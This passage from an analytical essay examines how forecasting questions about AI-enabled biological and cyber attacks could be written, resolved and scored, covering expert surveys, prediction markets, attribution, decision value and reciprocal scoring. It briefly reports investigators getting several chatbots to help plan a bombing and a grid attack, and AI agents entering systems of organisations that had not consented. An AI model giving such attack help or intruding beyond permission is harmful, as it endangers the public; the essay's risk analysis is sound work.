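*AI and biological risk* says that the first survey also counted $1 trillion in damage, so the two surveys' definitions may be closer than the institute's summaries suggest. If they do differ, the second definition is broader and should have produced a higher estimate, which makes the 0.3% figure harder to explain.

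The mix of people explains part of the gap, because superforecasters in the first survey had expected the VCT result to raise the risk only to 0.7%, but that is still more than twice the second panel's median. The second panel's estimates also varied widely. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a different 77 people could easily have produced a different median. Some panelists may not have known that AI had matched the virologists. Others may have thought that safeguards had offset the danger, since Anthropic had introduced stricter protections by then.

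A high test score may also seem more dangerous when it is hypothetical than after it has happened. An expert asked in January 2025 to imagine AI matching top virologists might have pictured amateurs being able to do the same work. By the autumn, AI had matched top virologists on the test, but there was little sign that amateurs could do that work. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys can't establish it because different people answered each one. The institute could test it by asking the first panel the original question again.

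Estimates based on laboratory results look more stable, but they are for results that have not occurred. The first panel gave 1.25% if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, and the second gave 1.3% if half of the novices completed Active Site's core tasks. The agreement is partly coincidence, since influenza is harder to make than Active Site's harmless virus. Nobody knows whether forecasters would raise their estimates as much as they said they would, or whether laboratory success would also seem less alarming once it happened.

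The first panel expected AI to take at least five more years to match the virologists on a written test, but it did so sooner. The second panel expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, and the actual improvement was smaller. Given both errors, anyone who uses a test score to predict laboratory uplift should probably assume a weaker connection than either panel did.

### Existing public questions

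Most questions on public forecasting platforms rely on someone's judgement that AI is dangerous. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* asked whether OpenAI would report a system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by the end of 2025. This score rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before safeguards are applied. Six forecasters put the probability at 27% in January 2025, and *AI and biological risk* later listed it at 65%.

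The question indirectly concerns knowledge proxies, because OpenAI's rating depends partly on written tests. As with Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, a resolver might also have to decide whether a precautionary rating counts, because OpenAI said at GPT-5's release that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. Its question *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* resolves Yes if AI has enough knowledge to "fill in all the missing pieces" of an attack by the end of 2026. Despite the "end-to-end" in the title, nobody has to carry out any step. Traders have put this at 64%. One of them doubted that a company would announce such a finding clearly. The question's author replied that "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production" would be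 too vague for a Yes, but that rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably be enough.

Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* was more explicit about using graded plans. It defined access to a pandemic agent as "a theoretical plan deemed workable by biology/virology experts, not acquiring a pandemic agent". It required a new report, similar to the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, in which people with AI got "far easier access" than people without it. If no such report appeared, the question would resolve as not applicable. The author, who worked at SecureBio but not on AI evaluations, named two people to consult if the answer was unclear. This precaution was useful because one trader argued that OpenAI's tests of its o1 models might already justify a Yes, although those tests didn't measure uplift, since they compared the models'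 answers with experts' answers.

Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* uses uplift as its criterion. The AI must "meaningfully" improve the ability of non-experts to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, develop weapons or cause other severe harm, and being "a somewhat better search engine" isn't enough. The resolver will rely on the companies' reports, or on independent ones if the companies' seem untrustworthy. Traders put the probability at 57% by January 2026 and 87% by January 2030, but only four people had traded. The question also combines cyber and biology, so it could resolve Yes because of hacking alone.

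A question that can resolve Yes in several ways tends to resolve on the easiest one. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* covers people with only a high-school education and resolves Yes if any of five conditions is met. One is an actual or foiled attack in which "investigators or courts conclude" that AI "materially enabled the attempt". Another is a new regulation that cites the risk from non-experts as a reason. Because such a regulation would be enough without any attack, the market's 70% is weak evidence about the chance of one.

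Some options in Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* come closer to completed attack steps. One requires AI to "execute a cyberattack against a hardened target" when given a detailed strategy, and another requires it to enable someone with introductory training to create a known CBRN threat. Traders gave these a 4% and 17% chance of being reached first, so a low figure doesn't mean that they consider the capability unlikely. One trader asked whether a list of steps would satisfy the second option or somebody would have to produce "an actual proof-of-concept". The wording doesn't settle this, and the market's author will choose whichever option he is at least 90% confident was met first.

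None of these questions depends on a stated VCT score or on the share of novices who complete a laboratory sequence. The institute's question about a repeat of Active Site's trial would be a better model for a public platform. Its answer is a percentage, it specifies the tasks and the number of participants, and there is a 2025 result for comparison. Its writer would only have to add a deadline and say how the question resolves if nobody repeats the trial.

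## Questions that resolve only on a real attack

Even a repeat of Active Site's trial would measure only harmless tasks. The one criterion that leaves no gap between the evidence and the harm is an attack itself, as in this example:

> *Invented question G.* Before 31 December 2031, will someone use AI to carry out a biological attack that kills more than 100,000 people? The question resolves Yes if a court or a national government publicly concludes that the attack took place, that the attacker used AI, and that the attacker would have failed without it. Otherwise it resolves No.

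The question resolves No unless a government or court publicly establishes all three facts before the deadline. A Yes would matter, but a No could mean that AI gave attackers no help, that nobody tried, that police stopped the attempt, or that investigators couldn't find out what happened.

### Why nobody can stage the attack

Researchers can't settle Question G early by having people make the real agent under supervision. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its member states from developing, producing or acquiring biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, and requires them to prohibit such work on their territory. The treaty allows defensive research, so a government laboratory can keep small amounts of a pathogen to develop a vaccine, but a study in which novices tried to make a weapon would be very hard to defend on those grounds.

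The convention doesn't provide anyone to resolve these questions either. It has no inspectors. A member state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Research ethics would rule out the study even if the law allowed it. According to METR, Active Site needed an ethics board's approval even for its harmless trial. Such a board weighs what researchers would learn from a study against the danger to participants and others, and a more precise estimate of uplift couldn't justify risking an epidemic.

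RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes a 2023 briefing next to the White House by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector. He brought US officials a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled, and said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration evidently impressed the officials, but it would not resolve Question G or even a much weaker question, because nobody assembled the ingredients, Casagrande was an expert, and the briefing was private.

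### Secrecy and early arrests

Companies and governments also have evidence that they don't publish. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the specific techniques. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu experiments that also had legitimate uses. Anthropic estimated that Claude had provided only limited uplift, partly because the company's filters had kept the researcher from using its more capable models. That estimate may well be right, but outsiders can't check it.

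OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons but did not alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Mediafax. No US federal law required it to. People familiar with similar requests to other companies' chatbots couldn't tell whether the users wanted a weapon or were testing what the chatbot would answer.

When police learn of a plot, they try to stop it long before it could resolve a question like G. In November 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor they suspected of planning mass poisonings with the toxin ricin. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that investigators later charged him and two other men, and alleged that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court had tested the allegations when investigators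 filed the charges.

Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says that the doctor in this case followed detailed instructions from a handler and also used search engines and ChatGPT for research. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says it isn't clear whether the AI's answers contributed anything. If the allegations are true, a question about "a plot in which someone used AI" would resolve Yes. Resolving a question about uplift would require knowing what he could have done with the handler and the search engines alone.

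Counting foiled plots would give forecasters more events, but it would make each one harder to judge. Whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether the plot would have succeeded if police had not intervened, and whether it would have failed without AI.

As of October 2026, no public case had come close to meeting Question G's conditions. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described the use of AI for biological weapons as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

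### Who did it, and whether they needed AI

If an attack happened, investigators would first have to work out who was responsible, a process called attribution. *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, by Bidwell and Bhatt, says US policy treats attribution as the main way to deter biological attacks. The FBI took seven years to conclude who had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports that the suspect died as the FBI was preparing charges, so no criminal trial tested the case against him. A question written in 2001 with a five-year deadline would have expired two years before the FBI reached its conclusion.

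The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) confirms that the FBI correctly identified the strain of the bacterium, but the expert committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

Methods have improved since then. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) describes a 2021 contest to identify which laboratory had engineered a piece of DNA. The best system chose correctly from more than 1,300 laboratories 81.9% of the time. However, the contest used plasmids, small DNA molecules that researchers commonly share. Such a system can also recognise only laboratories whose work is in its training data. Most laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are missing from the public collections, and a novice working in secret would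 be missing too. The article concludes that genetic evidence alone is unlikely to identify an attacker, even when it shows that someone engineered the pathogen.

A real attack would provide even less evidence about whether the attacker had used a chatbot. The start-up Radical Numerics says its software can recognise pathogens engineered with AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The software might detect the use of a design tool, but a natural pathogen grown with a chatbot's advice would carry no such trace. Investigators would need the attacker's devices or the AI company's records.

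Proof that the attacker used AI would still leave the counterfactual problem, which is that nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. A trial can at least supply a probability. Suppose AI raises the success rate of people like the attacker from p₀ to p₁ and never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Among those who succeed with AI, the share who needed it is then:

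(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the earlier invented example, AI made a novice ten times as likely to succeed and an expert twice as likely. If an attack succeeded, the chance that AI had been necessary would be 90% for the novice and 50% for the expert. A resolver who only needed "more likely than not" would say Yes for the novice but couldn't decide about the expert, because the chance exceeds 50% only when AI more than doubles the success rate.

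Details of the case could change these figures. AI would look more important if records showed that the attacker had failed for a year, asked a model what was wrong and succeeded the next week, and less important if the attacker had a handler with good instructions. But without at least a rough idea of p₀ and p₁, a resolver has little to start from. The resolver would therefore probably still need a trial to apply Question G's last condition.

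These conditions make a public Yes much less likely than an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large attack by 2031 is 4%. If a government or court identifies the attacker in time in half of those cases, finds that the attacker used AI in half of the remaining cases, and concludes in one in five of those that the attacker would otherwise have failed, the chance of a Yes is 0.2%. A forecaster who gives Question G a probability of 0.2% could therefore think a large attack is much more likely than that.

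### Where cyber differs

Most of the legal obstacle does not apply to cyberattacks, because network owners can consent to tests. Real cyberattacks are also common. The head of MI5 said that AI is "already supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders, and in the same speech described biological misuse as a future risk. During tests, AI agents have entered the systems of organisations that had not consented.

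When events are frequent, it is possible to measure a change in their rate. Suppose companies of a certain type normally suffer a total of 100 serious intrusions a year, and AI raises the number to 120. Over five years the total would rise from 500 to 600, while chance would typically move it by only about 22. That would be convincing evidence of an increase, although companies hide some intrusions. The number could also rise because more criminals were attacking or more victims were reporting intrusions.

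Investigators can also study the counterfactual more closely after a cyberattack than after a biological attack. They can rebuild the victim's network as a cyber range and ask people with skills similar to the attacker's to attack it, some with AI and some without. This would not prove what the original attacker would have done, but it would give a resolver estimates of p₀ and p₁ for almost the same task. Doing the same for a biological attack would require people to carry out the attack again.

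A question about a cyberattack has a reasonable chance of being answered publicly if it depends on whether AI carried out particular steps. Requiring that the attack "would have failed without AI" makes the question much harder to resolve, because criminals can often buy tools or hire someone instead of using AI.

### What an answer is worth to a decision

The decision value of a question is how much its answer can improve someone's choice, given when the answer arrives. A question has no decision value if the person would make the same choice whatever the answer, or if the answer arrives too late to affect the choice.

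Suppose a government doesn't know whether the yearly risk of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.3% or 1.5%, and considers the two equally likely. These figures come from the earlier survey of experts, but the rest of the example, including the even odds, is invented for illustration. The example also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year.

The chance of a year without an attack is 99.7% if the risk is low and 98.5% if it is high. Five years without an attack multiply the odds of the higher risk by (0.985 / 0.997)⁵, or 0.941. A government that started with even odds would therefore lower its probability of the higher risk only from 50% to about 48.5%.

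Suppose a laboratory trial has a 50% chance of finding large uplift if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. The finding is five times as likely if the risk is high, so it raises the odds of high risk from 1:1 to 5:1, and the probability from 50% to about 83%.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it | Probability of the higher risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five years without an attack | 95.6% | 48.5% |
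| An attack within five years | 4.4% | 83% |
| A trial that finds large uplift | 30% | 83% |
| A trial that doesn't | 70% | 36% |

An attack would be no stronger evidence of the higher risk than the positive trial, because both are about five times more likely under the higher risk. It would take about 133 years without an attack to lower the odds of the higher risk as much as the positive trial raises them.

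Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion, and safeguards costing $8 billion a year would cut a 1.5% annual risk to 0.3% but do nothing if the risk was already 0.3%. If the risk is 1.5%, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $12 billion a year, so they are worth buying only if the probability of the higher risk is above two-thirds. The government shouldn't buy them at a probability of either 50% or 48.5%. After a positive trial, their expected benefit is $10 billion a year, and the government should buy them for a net gain of $2 billion a year. Since there is a 30% chance of that result, the trial is worth $600 million for each year the decision stands, or about 300 times what Active Site's trial cost.

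The trial's value depends on what the safeguards cost. Its result could change the government's decision only if they cost between about $4.3 billion and $10 billion a year. If they cost more, the government wouldn't buy them even after a positive result, and if they cost less, it should buy them even after a negative one.

By the same calculation, the answer to "Will there be an attack within five years?" is worth about $90 million for each later year. The government would change its choice only if the answer were yes, which has just a 4.4% chance. By then, the disaster that the safeguards were supposed to prevent would already have happened.

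A question that resolves only on a real attack usually resolves Yes too late to inform the main decision, and attributing the attack could delay the answer by years. A Yes can still help a government prevent a second attack, but some decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, could not be reversed.

### What attack questions are still good for

Attack questions can help constrain estimates of the base rate, meaning how often such attacks have happened. Transformer notes that the anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, although American universities produce almost 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences. Twenty-five years without a deadlier attack are compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 11% (a one-sided 95% limit). The record is therefore evidence against expecting such attacks every few years, but it can't help distinguish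 a yearly chance of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

Smaller events provide more data. Forecasters could predict how many people prosecutors will charge with planning a biological attack next year, and how many of the charge sheets will mention AI. The counts would depend on how well the police worked and what they disclosed, but they would be available every year and would give some indication of how many people try.

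A single attack question is a poor check on forecasters. If no attack happens, the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, is 0.000009 for someone who said 0.3% and 0.000225 for someone who said 1.5%, and both scores are nearly perfect. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes about 100 different questions to distinguish reliably between skilled forecasters and lucky ones, and rare events would presumably require more. But a large set of such questions can work. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated disasters should expect about five of them to happen, and 15 would suggest that their estimates were too low. A few years without an attack can also be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. If the yearly risk were 50%, the chance of five years without an attack would be only 3%.

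These questions may be most useful for planning the response, because writing their criteria exposes what nobody has arranged. The criteria have to specify which authority would announce the cause of an epidemic, how long it would have and whether it could get a chatbot company's records. George (2023) told the US Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the country had no plan or apparatus for determining how and why biological events began. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for investment in forensics and attribution, and in November 2026 the commission still considered the country not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next attack. A question about how quickly a government could attribute a simulated attack would resolve after an exercise, when there was still time to fix the problems before a real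 attack.

### Conditional questions and surrogate results

A tournament could try to inform policy without waiting for an attack by asking conditional questions. It could ask for the risk of an attack if the government requires safeguards, and again if it doesn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why the difference between the two answers can mislead, using the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is most likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster can predict more deaths with the mandate while believing that it saves lives.

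Forecasts about safeguards have the same problem. Suppose safeguards would cut the risk of an attack by a third, from 1.5% to 1% if the danger is high and from 0.3% to 0.2% if it is low. The two levels are equally likely, and the government adopts the safeguards 80% of the time if the danger is high and 20% of the time if it is low. The risk is then 0.84% in the cases where the government adopts them and 0.54% where it doesn't. Someone who compared forecasts for the two cases would wrongly conclude that the safeguards made attacks more likely.

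Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. This asks about cause directly, but the question can't resolve because nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy. The main weakness of conditional questions here is that those that resolve may not reveal cause, and rewording them to ask about cause makes them impossible to resolve.

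A surrogate endpoint, such as the completion rate in a harmless laboratory trial, resolves without an attack, and it did well in the decision example. Its main weakness is that nobody can check how strongly it predicts attacks, because there are almost no attacks to compare it with. The example assumed that large uplift in a trial was five times as likely under the higher risk as under the lower. If it were only twice as likely, a positive result would raise the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 67%, the point at which the government is indifferent, and the trial would have no value.

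Easier surrogates are more exposed to this problem. In November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an assault on the electrical grid. The test was official and its result is public, which makes it ideal for resolving a question. But it covered only planning, so turning the result into a change in the risk of a successful attack would take a lot of judgement.

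### A trusted body that answers in private

If the evidence has to stay secret, a body with access to it could decide the answer and publish only Yes or No. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that might have that access. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* quotes the head of MI5 as saying that the centre draws on other bodies' expertise to produce assessments "which separate the bluster from the realities". Nothing suggests the centre has offered to resolve forecasting questions.

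Such a body could answer questions that are otherwise practically unanswerable, such as whether anyone made a serious attempt last year with substantial help from AI. It would still face the counterfactual problem, since secret files don't show what would have happened without AI either. The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the answer. A security service might prefer a Yes that supports its budget, or a No that protects an operation. Forecasters who were marked wrong would learn little, because they couldn't see which part of their reasoning had failed.

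Fixing the criteria in advance would help, as would having a second body examine the same evidence and publish whether it agrees. But two agencies of one government may have the same interests, and agencies of different governments may be unwilling to share the files.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts even if the event never happens. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer they come. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural point on which people who can't communicate would converge.

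Nothing guarantees that forecasters will answer carefully. If they all expected each other to answer zero without thinking, answering zero would earn the full prize. Karger and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, one forecaster whom the others know to be careful is enough to prevent this outcome, because only a careful answer can match that person's. They therefore recruit forecasters with strong track records.

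In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 members of the public answered ten questions about near-term events such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group earned money for forecasts close to the real outcomes, and the reciprocal scoring group earned money for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. The central estimates of the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. On a measure that covered the full range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group paid for matching the outcomes.

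In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the overall median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. Of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was only about 15%.

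The main weakness of reciprocal scoring, as the COVID-19 forecast shows, is that it rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong in the same direction. Forecasters have already made shared errors about AI uplift, since every group surveyed about Active Site's trial overestimated how many novices would finish. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who expected almost nobody to finish would have scored better by moving closer to the others. The laboratory result exposed that error, but no such result would expose a shared error about the yearly risk of an attack.

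Someone with unusual information has a reason to leave it out of a forecast if the other group probably doesn't have it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This reply fails for secret information, such as classified intelligence or a developer's unpublished results, which may be the most important evidence about biological attacks.

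The payment rule would also need to change for small probabilities. If the other group's median is 1.5%, a forecaster who answers 0.3% is wrong by a factor of five but loses almost nothing under a rule based on squared distance. A rule based on ratios would give forecasters a reason to think about the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. Even with that change, the published tests cover ordinary quantities with plenty of past data, so they are weak evidence that the method works for events that have never happened.

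Reciprocal scoring is most useful for estimates that can't be checked against any event, such as how much more likely a positive trial would be if the risk of an attack were high than if it were low. Forecasters could estimate that ratio under reciprocal scoring and predict the trial's result under ordinary scoring. Their predictions could then be checked within a few years, and their estimates of the ratio would at least be compared with those of a second group of skilled forecasters.
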